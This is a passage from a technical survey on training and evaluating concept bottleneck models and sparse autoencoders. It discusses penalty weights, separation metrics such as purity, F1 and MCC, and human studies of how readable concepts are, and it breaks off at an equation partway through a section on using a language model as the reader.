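Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Towards more holistic interpretability*, also use concept labels. They found that ordinary bottleneck models often place a bird's head or tail in the background, and added a loss that sorts filters into groups with similar responses. Their model classified 66.2% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary version. However, the loss averages each filter's response over the whole image before comparing it with others, so a filter for beds and one for lamps would look similar if both objects appeared in the same rooms, however far apart they were. The grouping may make features more coherent, but it does not depend on where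 in the image each filter responds.

### Checking a model that has no concept labels

Without labels, nobody can say where a concept ought to be, but its own map makes a claim that anyone can test. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues require that if $S_i$ is the map of concept $i$ and one keeps only the part of the photograph it highlights, concept $i$ should be the strongest:

$$\arg\max_j f(x \odot S_i)_j = i$$

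Here $f(x)_j$ is the activation of concept $j$ and $\odot$ multiplies the image by the map, pixel by pixel. The reverse test is to cover the highlighted area and see whether the activation falls. If a concept passes only the first test, another part of the image may also activate it.

A black rectangle used to cover part of an image can itself affect the network. Huang and colleagues suggest two less disruptive methods: blurring the background by increasing amounts, and using TravelingBirds, a version of CUB that places the birds in front of unrelated scenes. If concept 13 represents the bird, its activation should stay nearly the same when the branch and sky change.

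### Concepts that have no location

Lighting, weather and the style of a room are visible throughout a photograph, so the uniform map with 2 bits of entropy is correct for these concepts. Raman and colleagues note that the local region of such a concept is the entire input, so every model satisfies locality automatically, and they leave these concepts out of their tests.

A locality penalty cannot, on its own, exempt concepts that depend on the whole input, such as "overcast". If the penalty is strong, the model may drop "overcast" or replace it with a local feature that usually accompanies it, such as a grey patch in the top corner. The replacement would have a compact map but fail on any photograph without sky. Concepts that compare places are also hard to localize. "Head darker than body" needs two regions, and a bird is small only in relation to something else in the picture. In a beer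 review, the tone may depend on the whole text rather than any ten-word span.

One solution is to exempt a few concepts, say 4 of the 20, from the locality penalty. But these four could encode whatever the other 16 don't capture well, including the species itself. Measuring accuracy with the four set to their averages would show how much the model relies on them. Moving the birds to new backgrounds would show whether the four respond to the scene, as a lighting concept should, or to the bird.

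## Setting the weights and measuring whether the concepts separate

After choosing the penalties, the designer has to set a weight for each one. Comparing total losses cannot show which weights are best, because changing a weight changes how the total is calculated. The designer therefore has to measure accuracy and concept separation directly, and record them as two results.

A workable procedure is to train a baseline model without the diversity, stability and locality penalties, then add one penalty at a time at several weights, training every setting with at least five seeds. A difference in results between two weights means little if it is smaller than the spread between seeds. Combinations are also worth training because the penalties interact. For example, SENN's stability penalty may work better alongside a diversity penalty that removes duplicate concepts. Three penalties, each on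 or off, make eight combinations, or 40 runs with five seeds each.

Separation should be measured with something other than the penalty. If a diversity penalty is meant to reduce the cosine similarity between image features, a lower cosine shows only that the optimiser reduced the penalty. The correlation between activations, or a comparison with known concepts, is better evidence of separation.

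### When a penalty changes the solution

Suppose the bird classifier can end up in one of two solutions. Solution A has a task loss of 0.30 and an overlap between concepts of 0.60. Solution B has a task loss of 0.33 and an overlap of 0.10. With a diversity weight of $\lambda$, their totals are

$$L_A = 0.30 + 0.60\lambda, \qquad L_B = 0.33 + 0.10\lambda$$

B has the lower total only if $0.50\lambda > 0.03$, so the weight must exceed 0.06. At 0.05 the totals are 0.330 for A and 0.335 for B, so the model keeps its overlapping concepts despite the penalty. At 0.10 they are 0.36 and 0.34, so B's is lower.

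Now add a solution C, which has no overlap because it has lost most of its useful concepts. Its task loss is 0.90, and it beats B only when the weight exceeds 5.7. B therefore wins at any weight between 0.06 and 5.7, so a designer who tries 0.1, 0.3 and 1 will see no difference. It is more useful to try weights spaced by factors of three or ten than by small steps.

The threshold depends on how the code computes the overlap. Twenty concepts form 190 pairs, so summing the overlaps, rather than averaging them as in the example, lowers the threshold to about 0.0003. A weight from another paper can't be reused without its formula, and even with the formula it may not transfer, because the task loss may be on a different scale.

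The calculation also assumes that training finds the solution with the lowest total. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can stay in A even when B is better if every path from A to B passes through worse solutions. This is another reason to use several seeds.

### BotCL's ablation

By default, Wang and colleagues set the weight of BotCL's distinctiveness loss to 0.05 and that of its consistency loss to 0.01. The contrastive loss and the term that pushes activations towards 0 or 1 each have a weight of 0.1. In their ablation, they varied one weight at a time and left the others at these defaults.

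On natural photographs, neither the distinctiveness weight nor the consistency weight had much effect on accuracy, though accuracy on the birds dropped slightly when a weight was zero. On the synthetic shapes, where the true concepts are known, changing the weights changed the concept scores but left accuracy fairly steady. Training also failed with large distinctiveness weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that small weights help, and that quite different sets of concepts may classify equally well.

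They do not explain the failures. One possible cause is that the distinctiveness loss leaves out any concept that no image in the batch contains, so with a high weight on this loss, training can reduce the penalty by switching concepts off.

Accuracy does not measure whether the concepts overlap, so it cannot show whether a diversity penalty has worked. In the example above, A and B could classify exactly the same photographs correctly. The flat accuracy curves are therefore not evidence that the penalties do nothing, or that they have no drawbacks.

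Choosing the number of concepts by accuracy is risky for the same reason. According to *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), BotCL was most accurate with 100 concepts for the ten digits and 150 for 50 bird species, and training failed with 300 or more. An explanation of a handwritten 7 in terms of 100 concepts would be hard to read. In another run on the digits, only eight of the 20 concepts ever activated, so a model can also use far fewer concepts than it was designed with.

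### Completeness, purity and distinctiveness

The synthetic shapes allow a direct test of whether the concepts separate. Each image is a seven-by-seven grid with at most one shape in each cell. Logical rules about the five relevant shapes, such as "shape 2 and shape 3, or shape 4 and shape 5", determine the image's labels. An image can have several of the 15 labels.

The measures start from coverage. A concept covers a shape in an image if its highlighted area includes more than 90% of the shape's cell, and $\text{Cov}_{s\kappa}$ is the share of images containing shape $s$ in which concept $\kappa$ covers it. A matching step then gives each of the five shapes its own concept, so that the total coverage is as high as possible. From these five pairs, Wang and colleagues compute three scores:

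- Completeness is the average coverage of a shape by its own concept.
- Purity is that coverage divided by the concept's total coverage of all five shapes, again averaged over the pairs.
- Distinctiveness is the average difference in coverage between two of the matched concepts, taken over all pairs of concepts and all five shapes.

If a concept covers its own shape in 90% of images and one other shape in 30%, it contributes 0.9 to completeness and $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$ to purity.

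As a baseline, Wang and colleagues ran k-means, a standard clustering method, on the features of an ordinary image network and treated each cluster centre as a concept. They then trained a classifier on the resulting activations. They used principal component analysis (PCA) as a second baseline.

| Concepts | Method | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | k-means | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.215 | 0.652 |
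| 5 | PCA | 0.458 | 0.170 | 0.298 | 0.571 |
| 5 | BotCL | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.281 | 0.835 |
| 15 | k-means | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 | 0.747 |
| 15 | PCA | 0.432 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.645 |
| 15 | BotCL | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 0.998 |

With 15 concepts, k-means had almost perfectly pure concepts but got about a quarter of the answers wrong. BotCL got nearly every answer right, but its concepts often covered more than one shape. Choosing between them on accuracy would therefore mean choosing the model with less pure concepts. The k-means result also shows that the image features already distinguished the shapes well, so the mixing in BotCL's concepts was not an unavoidable result of the features.

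Distinctiveness is the least trustworthy of the three scores because concepts that mix several shapes can score higher than ideal ones. Five ideal concepts, each covering one shape completely and nothing else, would score only 0.4, since any two of them differ on two of the five shapes. Concepts that cover different combinations of shapes can reach 0.6. BotCL's 0.452 is therefore higher than ideal concepts would score, and with five concepts, PCA had the highest distinctiveness of the three methods despite a purity of 0.170.

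Purity is also incomplete because it counts only the five shapes that matter. A concept that covered its own shape and all ten noise shapes would still score 1. With 15 concepts, ten have no partner, and all the scores exclude them even if they are copies of the other five.

### F1 after one-to-one matching

Most datasets with concept labels record whether a concept is present but not where, so the usual score is F1 after one-to-one matching. Suppose concept 4 is active in 40 photographs, 30 of which show a yellow head, and 60 photographs in the dataset show one. Precision is 30/40, recall is 30/60, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.6. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the learned concepts with the labelled ones, and the final score is the average F1 over the pairs. Because the matching is one-to-one, two learned concepts that both detect yellow heads can't both count as successes.

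De Santis and colleagues used this score to compare LCBM with other unsupervised models, over three seeds:

| Model | F1, even or odd digits | F1, CIFAR-100 | F1, CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL, reconstruction | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| BotCL, contrast | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| SENN | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| LCBM | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Here too, the models rank differently on accuracy than on concept matching. On CUB200, contrastive BotCL was more accurate than SENN, but SENN's concepts matched the labelled attributes slightly better. On the even/odd task, contrastive BotCL was the most accurate of the four models, at 98.0%, but its concepts matched the ten digits much less well than LCBM's did. This may be partly due to the contrastive loss, which favours concepts that copy the class label when there are only two classes.

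SENN scores higher than BotCL without any term that compares concepts with one another, but the models also differ in their architecture, including SENN's relevance network and LCBM's concept embeddings, and in their reconstruction and classification losses. Any of these differences could account for the gap, so the experiment can't show that BotCL's penalties are worse than having none. Isolating a penalty's effect requires training the same network on the same data with the same seeds, once with the penalty's weight at zero and once with it above zero.

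The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. For an attribute present in 30% of photographs, a concept that is active in every photograph has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.3, which gives an F1 of 0.46. SENN's 0.41 could therefore be a good score if the attributes are rare, or worse than an always-active concept's if they are common. Publishing the always-active concept's score next to the model's would show which is true.

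### Four checks on a labelled concept

An F1 score does not show where else in the layer a concept's information might be. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures that do. They apply them to a subspace, a set of directions in a network's activations, but a single variable can take its place. For concept 4 and the label "yellow head", the designer would train small classifiers and ask:

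- how accurately concept 4 predicts yellow heads (retention);
- how accurately the other 19 concepts predict yellow heads (leakage, in a different sense from the leakage of class information);
- how badly concept 4 predicts some other attribute, such as wing bars (purity, again a different measure from BotCL's);
- how badly the other 19 predict wing bars once concept 4 is gone (interference).

High retention and purity are good, as are low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues tested these measures on the text model BERT, with gender and profession as the two concepts. Two methods each found a gender subspace with nearly perfect retention, but a classifier could still predict gender from what lay outside one subspace and could barely do so for the other. So even if a variable contains all the information about a concept, that information may also exist elsewhere, in which case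 deleting the variable may not change the model's behaviour.

If yellow heads and wing bars tend to occur on the same species, no variable can score perfectly on both retention and purity. The scores should be compared with those of the whole layer and with those from always guessing the most common answer. Naowarat and colleagues also use separate data for finding the subspace, training the classifiers and testing them, because a method that guarantees zero leakage on the data it was fitted to had some leakage on new data.

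### When a high score is an artefact

Research on identifiability mostly uses two other scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true factor with one learned variable and averages the correlations. The DCI disentanglement score uses a predictor trained for each factor to measure whether each learned variable is important for predicting only one factor. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on artificial encoders whose quality they knew in advance. Each common score failed in at least one ordinary situation.

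Correlated factors inflate the MCC. Suppose a model has learned $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$ instead of bird size $z_1$ and light $z_2$, both with variance 1. If size and light are independent, each mixture has a correlation of 0.89 with the factor it weights more heavily. If size and light have a correlation of 0.9, that figure rises to 0.99, although the model mixes them just as much. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC approaches 1 as the factors become perfectly correlated, and they measured scores of up to 0.97 for entangled encoders. The DCI score, in contrast, can be too low, falling close to zero even when the mixing is mild.

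The MCC can fail to reveal missing factors because it is computed only over matched pairs. An encoder that kept only one of ten factors still scored a perfect 1. Extra variables can inflate the DCI score. For an encoder that mixed its factors, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 variables per factor to 0.80 with ten.

With few labelled examples, even random numbers can get a high MCC, because matching picks the best of many accidental correlations. In one setting with half as many variables as examples, random numbers scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider the MCC unreliable when the number of variables exceeds a tenth of the number of examples. By that rule, 20 bird concepts require at least 200 labelled photographs, and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features requires more than 650,000 labelled examples, which few studies have.

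A third score, $R^2$, measures how well a linear combination of all the variables predicts each factor. It stayed near zero for noise, but it does not distinguish a disentangled model from a rotated one, because combining the rotated model's mixtures of size and light still predicts both factors perfectly. It is sensible to report several scores, the number of factors found, and the same scores for an encoder that outputs random numbers.

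### Steering one concept and watching the others

All these scores measure what a concept's activation is associated with, not the effect of changing it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared the two on features from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the models' activations.

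For each feature $i$ and concept $j$, let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of the feature for predicting the concept. The scores are

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij} \log R_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij} \log R_{ij}$$

with the importances scaled to add up to 1 within each sum, and the base of the logarithm chosen so that an even spread gives 0. $D_i$, the disentanglement, is 1 if the feature matters for only one concept. $C_j$, also called completeness but unrelated to BotCL's measure, is 1 if the concept depends on only one feature.

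Most features responded to a single concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many features (low completeness). A simple classifier generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off. This suggests that steering would be weak but specific. For example, changing a "past tense" feature would have a limited effect on tense and none on sentiment.

Mueller and colleagues then took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used a classifier on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed. They define a feature's selectivity as the size of its effect on its own target divided by the total of its effects on the other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training data, so the combined side effects were usually larger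 than the intended effect. Since each total covers seven to nine values of other concepts, a selectivity of 0.25 still means that the target changed about twice as much as the average non-target value. A few features had selectivity above 1.

When the researchers steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of steering them separately ($R^2$ of at least 0.98), so the side effects did not come from features interfering with each other. This matters for diversity penalties because one might expect orthogonal features to have separate effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that training for orthogonality may not recover independent mechanisms.

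The experiment covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, and intervening at five times the maximum activation is extreme. The classifier on the last layer is only a proxy for the text the model would write. Still, artificial sentences with known labels should be an easy case, and the correlational scores did not predict the result.

The test needs adapting for the bird classifier, where overwriting concept 4 cannot change the other 19 activations because the classifier receives them as separate inputs. A better version is to edit the photograph, for example by recolouring the head, and record which activations change.

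### Selecting a model without concept labels

Most people who train these models don't know the true concepts, so they can't compare the learned ones with them. One option is to test the penalties first on data where the true concepts are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from known directions. One of its measures is the share of an autoencoder's features that track a unique true direction, which drops when several features track the same one. Such tests can rule out a bad penalty, but Locatello and colleagues found that settings chosen on one dataset did little better than chance on another.

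For the real data, the best-known selection rule is agreement between runs. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, call theirs Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking. The designer trains several models per setting that differ only in their seeds, compares each model with the others, and takes the median similarity as its score. To compare two models, they compute the similarity $R(a,b)$ between every variable $a$ in one and every variable $b$ in the other, ignoring signs. Each variable that carries information then contributes

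$$\frac{r^2}{\sum R}$$

where $r$ is its strongest similarity and the sum runs over all its similarities. A variable with similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 contributes 0.81. One with 0.6, 0.6 and 0 contributes only 0.30, because it has no clear counterpart.

*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) states the rule's two assumptions, that disentangled models resemble one another and that entangled models are each entangled in their own way. Duan and colleagues tested the rule on models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with rankings based on true labels, or 0.60 when they also compared models across settings. The label-based rankings had an average correlation of only 0.67 with one another, so this is a good result for a method that uses no labels. In one test, five comparisons per model worked nearly as well as 45 (a correlation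 of 0.51 against 0.61).

A mistake that repeats across runs also gets a high score. A penalty on dependence could lead every run to the same wrong pair of concepts, as with beds and "match", and PCA gives identical results every time. Duan and colleagues list two other problems. A model that finds only some of the factors often outscores one that finds them all, so a weight that turns off half the concepts can look like an improvement. And a single good model among bad ones gets a low score because its results differ from theirs.

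Researchers still use the rule. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) chooses its sparsity level and learning rate by the median MCC between pairs of runs, and warns that reconstruction error can jump at a nearby setting while agreement still looks acceptable. For the bird classifier, a reasonable version would discard every setting that has accuracy more than, say, two points below the baseline or fewer active concepts than the designer needs, then choose the setting with the highest agreement among the rest. If several weights tie, the smallest is the safest choice.

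Poor agreement can come from too little training data rather than badly chosen weights. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of text and matched their features with those of a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was close to the reference throughout. A designer who tunes penalties on a small sample to save time may therefore mistake a shortage of data for a problem with the weights.

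Good reconstruction is poor evidence that a model has found the true features. On artificial data with known features, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four leading designs recovered 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. They also built baselines for real activations in which the features' directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. These baselines nearly equalled trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them on editing the model's behaviour. If a penalised model does not clearly beat a baseline like this, its score is not evidence that the penalty helps.

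Task labels can at least help identify which features are relevant to the task. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives every feature a decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label, and keeps the features that clearly beat their decoys. Of 512 highly active features in Pythia-70M, 129 passed for predicting the sentiment of film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise or spurious correlation, which goes too far, because even a genuine feature for verb tense should fail a test about sentiment. The method also doesn't measure whether concepts are separated, since two concepts can both be relevant to the label and still be badly mixed.

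### Symptoms, causes and remedies

A less obvious fault is the loss of "quiet" concepts, those that change few pixels. In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) made the position of a shape vary more in a set of simple images, and a variational autoencoder with weak supervision became much worse at learning the other concepts. Reconstruction error depends on how many pixels a concept changes, so a model can learn a large background and miss a bird's small wing bar.

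| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts activate on the same photographs | The diversity weight is too low, or the traits always occur together | Raise the weight tenfold; if nothing changes, add photographs that show the traits apart |
| Some concepts never activate | There are too many concepts, or switching them off avoids a penalty | Use fewer concepts; lower the weight; penalise concepts that are absent from a whole batch |
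| Training fails | A weight or the number of concepts is too high | Return to the last setting that worked and raise one weight at a time |
| Accuracy is high but concepts match several labels each | The task does not require separate concepts | Judge settings by purity or matched F1, not by accuracy |
| Small details are missing | Reconstruction favours whatever changes many pixels | Lower the reconstruction weight or use a contrastive loss |
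| Concepts change with the seed | Too little data, or assumptions that do not determine the concepts | Train on more data first, then strengthen the assumption |
| Runs agree but a concept barely varies | A stability penalty has produced a constant | Lower the weight and check the variance of each activation |

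## Testing whether people can read the concepts

A concept can score well on purity, matched F1 and agreement between runs and still mean nothing to people. To test whether people can read it, researchers have to show them what it responds to and give them a task they can get wrong. Ratings and free descriptions are easier to collect, but Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) argue in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* that these remain subjective even when averaged over many people.

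### What each task measures

| Task | What the participant does | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Says what a set of examples has in common | People can put the concept into words, provided their words agree |
| Finding an intruder | Picks the example that does not belong | The other examples visibly share something |
| Choosing a further example | Picks the new example that belongs with a set | People can extend the concept to new cases |
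| Predicting | Uses the explanation to guess the model's answer | The explanation conveys what the model will do |
| Reconstructing | Adjusts the concepts until a generated image matches a target | People know what changing each concept does |

Naming a concept is the task closest to what a user of the bird classifier has to do, because concept 7 has no name. But people can nearly always think of a name, since any ten photographs of birds have "bird" in common, whichever concept selected them. The test should therefore check whether people who name the same concept independently agree, and whether someone else can use the name to pick out further examples.

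Finding an intruder and choosing a further example both have right answers and a known chance level, which is 20% with five images. But a participant can answer correctly for the wrong reason. In an example question from De Santis and colleagues, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. A correct answer doesn't show which feature the participant noticed or which one the model uses. Researchers can address this by choosing intruders that share the obvious features, such as a black-headed bird among yellow-headed ones.

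Prediction tasks test the whole explanation, including the relevance scores, so they are more useful for judging a model than for judging its concepts. If a bar chart shows that most of the evidence favours "positive review", a participant can predict "positive" without understanding any of the concepts. Giving other participants the same chart with meaningless concept names would show how much the names help participants predict.

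Reconstruction is the most demanding task, and it directly tests disentanglement. Suppose a decoder draws a bird from two sliders. If one slider controls size and the other controls light, a participant can correct each difference from the target with one movement. If the sliders control the mixtures $u$ and $v$ from the rotation problem, the participant has to raise both by 0.71 to make the bird one unit larger in the same light. Participants using the mixed sliders should therefore make more movements, take longer and finish with a larger error.

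Testing whether people can read a concept requires a decoder whose images they can recognise. Parekh and colleagues have one, since they connect their concepts to a pretrained image generator. To test whether each concept changes images consistently, they trained a small classifier to tell images with the concept's activation raised from images with it set to zero. On birds, the classifier was right 85.0% of the time on average, but this does not show that people can read the concepts. One of the face concepts strengthens both a squint and a beard, which a classifier could easily detect but a person could not describe as one thing.

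### Choosing concepts, examples and baselines

Suppose that people find the intruder 90% of the time for 8 of the 20 bird concepts, and 20% of the time, which is chance, for the other 12. The average is 48%, but a study that tested only the 8 best concepts would report 90%. Researchers should therefore test every concept or draw a random sample, and should report how many concepts never activate.

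Showing people only the images that activate a concept most strongly, as many studies do, can also mislead them, because the classifier uses the concept's activation on every image. One of LCBM's concepts on CIFAR-100 seems to stand for trucks, yet De Santis and colleagues show it activating on a photograph of a turtle, which someone who had seen only the top images would not expect. A better test draws examples at random from strong, medium and weak activations, and takes the wrong answer options from images where the concept is inactive.

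Results also need baselines. Random regions or directions give a floor, and hand-labelled concepts give a realistic ceiling, because people do not agree perfectly even on those. Neither baseline shows the effect of a particular penalty, so participants must also judge concepts from the same network trained without that penalty.

Counting answers can overstate the evidence. If 30 people each judge the same 20 concepts from one training run, the study has 600 answers but only 20 concepts. More participants would make the estimate for those 20 more precise, but would not show what another seed would have produced.

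### BotCL and the choice of phrases

Wang and colleagues tested BotCL with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw test images with a concept's attention map and chose the phrases from a fixed vocabulary that best described the highlighted regions. Workers who found nothing consistent could answer "None of them". Twenty workers judged each concept for the handwritten digits, and 30 judged each concept for the birds. For comparison, the researchers marked regions by hand and also scribbled on the same images at random.

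They computed three scores. The discovery rate is the share of answers other than "None of them". Agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match exactly. Overlap is the mutual information between concepts. It measures how similar the answers for two concepts are, so lower is better.

| Images | Regions | Discovery rate | Agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Marked by hand | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.071 |
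| | BotCL | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| | Random scribbles | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.438 |
| Birds | Marked by hand | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| | BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| | Random scribbles | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |

The discovery rate for birds is the most encouraging result. Participants found a consistent element in 87.4% of their answers, compared with 94.9% for hand-marked regions and 21.2% for scribbles. Agreement was close to the level for hand-marked regions but only 0.530, so two people who looked at the same concept chose different answers nearly half the time. A fixed vocabulary probably helps too, since it includes descriptions that people might not have thought of.

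The evidence that the bird concepts are distinct is weak. BotCL's overlap of 0.549 is closer to the 0.574 of random scribbles than to the 0.512 of hand-marked regions. Wang and colleagues correctly call the scores close to those of manual annotation, but on birds the measure barely separates manual annotation from scribbling. On digits, where the measure has a much wider range, BotCL does clearly better than chance. The overlap for scribbles may also be high because people saw nothing in them. Nearly four in five answers about them were "None of them", so any two scribbled "concepts" would receive similar answers.

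Scribbles are an easy baseline because a map that always highlighted the middle of the bird would look more consistent than a scribble, even if no penalty had shaped it. Maps from BotCL trained without its consistency and distinctiveness losses would have been a more informative baseline, but the researchers measured the effect of those losses only with accuracy and automatic scores. The study therefore supports the claim that people find something recognisable in BotCL's concepts, but it doesn't show what made them recognisable.

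### LCBM compared with BotCL

De Santis and colleagues asked 72 people 18 questions each, half about LCBM's concepts and half about BotCL's. The questions covered three tasks:

- Participants looked for the intruder among five images.
- They saw four images from one concept and chose a fifth, with wrong options taken from other concepts of the same model.
- They named a concept in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

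In the two multiple-choice tasks, the researchers counted "None" as an error. To score the names, they turned them into vectors with a sentence encoder and measured how similar the vectors were. This gives credit when one person writes "bird" and another writes "sparrow". It can also give credit for opposites, because words such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and often have similar vectors.

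LCBM did better on all three tasks. Its largest leads were 25% in finding the intruder, 64% in choosing the further image and 0.35 in the similarity of names. If the tasks had equal numbers of questions, each person answered only three per task about each model. The images came from the sets that activate each concept most strongly, and De Santis and colleagues do not say how they chose the concepts. Participants were mostly men, many in their twenties, and knew the purpose of the study in advance.

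The wrong options in the further-image task make it a partial test of diversity, which is a good feature of the design. If two of a model's concepts look alike, people are more likely to choose an image from one when asked about the other. LCBM's especially large lead on this task could mean that its concepts are easier to tell apart as well as more coherent.

But people can also recognise concepts that explain very little. On CIFAR-10, one of LCBM's concepts collects horses and another collects trucks, which are both classes in the dataset. People could easily spot a frog among horses, but the horse concept only restates the prediction. A human study should therefore report how many of the recognised concepts just repeat a class.

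The study tests whole models, as the F1 comparison of these two models does, so it cannot show whether BotCL would be just as readable without its distinctiveness loss.

### Concepts that people can learn

Laina and colleagues tested whether people can learn groups of images that a machine has formed without labels. They took 3,000 clusters from each of two methods, SeLa and MoCo, which learn from unlabelled photographs. SeLa forms clusters during training, while the researchers clustered MoCo's image features afterwards. A participant saw ten random images from a cluster, then chose which of two new images belonged to it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The 25,829 participants completed about 12,000 different tasks, including versions with written descriptions.

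The researchers sorted the clusters by purity, which measures how closely a cluster matches one category of the ImageNet dataset and is 1 if all its images have the same label. They then took the wrong image either at random from outside the cluster or from the most similar other cluster.

| Purity | SeLa, random image | SeLa, similar cluster | MoCo, random image | MoCo, similar cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
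| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

When the wrong images were chosen at random, people were nearly perfect even on clusters that matched no single ImageNet category well. Comparing learned concepts with existing labels can therefore underestimate how readable the concepts are. For example, SeLa had separate clusters for indoor and beach volleyball, a difference people could see but ImageNet does not label.

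Accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% when the wrong images came from a similar cluster. Laina and colleagues suggest that the methods probably divide the data too finely, with three times as many clusters as ImageNet has categories. The drop matters for diversity because a test with random wrong images can give 98% accuracy even for groups that people can barely tell from their neighbours. The same could happen with concepts 4 and 11 of the bird classifier if both respond to yellow heads, since people would easily tell either concept from a random photograph but not from the other concept.

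In another version, people saw a written description instead of the ten examples, and the wrong answer was a random image. Accuracy was 78–84% for the least pure clusters and at least 94% for the rest. This was usually slightly lower than with examples, but occasionally the description worked better. For example, people did better with "low quality photo" than with ten blurry pictures, which they might have tried to group by subject. Automatic captions worked almost as well as human descriptions, which is useful when there are thousands of concepts to name.

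These were clusters rather than variables in a concept layer, so each image belonged to only one. A concept layer can assign several concepts to an image, such as a yellow head and a wing bar on the same bird. The test still works for a concept layer if the wrong image has a low activation for the concept being tested.

### ConRAT and the guessing of aspects

Antognini and Faltings tested their beer-review model, ConRAT, by showing workers only the words that one concept had selected. The workers had to guess the aspect, such as aroma or taste, and whether the reviewer liked it. With five aspects and two verdicts, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The 5,000 samples comprised 100 reviews for each combination of five models, five aspects and two span lengths. ConRAT had the highest success rate, even though its competitors were trained separately on ratings for each aspect.

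The task has an objective answer and tests whether a span makes sense on its own. It also favors concepts that match one of the five aspects. A concept that consistently selected comparisons with other beers would score badly, even if it were perfectly readable, because "comparison" is not one of those aspects.

An experiment on electronics reviews shows why a model's better score is weak evidence that its penalties help. The reviews contained the headings "pros:" and "cons:", so the researchers treated the first 50 words after the relevant heading as the correct explanation. With a single concept, ConRAT had an F1 score of 41.3, compared with 36.0 for the best of the four other models that select one explanation. A single concept has no other concept to overlap with, so the two diversity penalties cannot have caused this lead. Some of ConRAT's advantage on the beer reviews may also come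 from other parts of its design.

### CEDAR and lists of words

*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of a method called CEDAR. CEDAR takes the vector that a trained vision-language model computes for an image and learns a rotation that concentrates most of the information in a few coordinates. It names each coordinate with the word from a fixed vocabulary whose vector points in the most similar direction.

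In one study, 23 people compared two lists of five words for each of eight images, one from CEDAR and one from a Matryoshka autoencoder. They tended to prefer CEDAR's. In another, 22 people saw three words from each method, mixed together, and selected all those they judged relevant to the image, choosing more of CEDAR's. Randomising the order and hiding which method produced which words were sensible precautions, but eight images is a very small sample.

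Both tasks test whether the words fit the picture, not whether they fit the concept. For example, CEDAR names one coordinate "lure", but the images that activate it most show caught fish and anglers with their equipment, so "fishing" would be a better name. A participant who sees "lure" beside a picture of an angler may well accept it without learning what the coordinate responds to. Showing people several images for one coordinate and asking whether the word describes them all would test the name itself.

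### Training with a language model as the reader

The usual penalties act on vectors and only indirectly encourage readable concepts. A more direct approach is to test the concepts on a reader during training and penalise those the reader cannot follow. People would be too slow for this, so *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Wang, 2025) uses language models instead. (This is not the Wang who is first author of the BotCL paper.) The paper's text classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts, each of which assigns an attention value to every word.

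Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to classify with a consistency penalty and a distinctiveness penalty much like BotCL's. In the second, the language model GPT-4o receives the ten texts that activate a concept most strongly and summarises what they share in at most ten words, or reports that it found no relation. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then gets the summary and new texts, and marks the words that fit it. The added penalty is

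$$L_{\text{com}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \beta_m\; \text{mean}\,\|A_m - S_m\|^2$$

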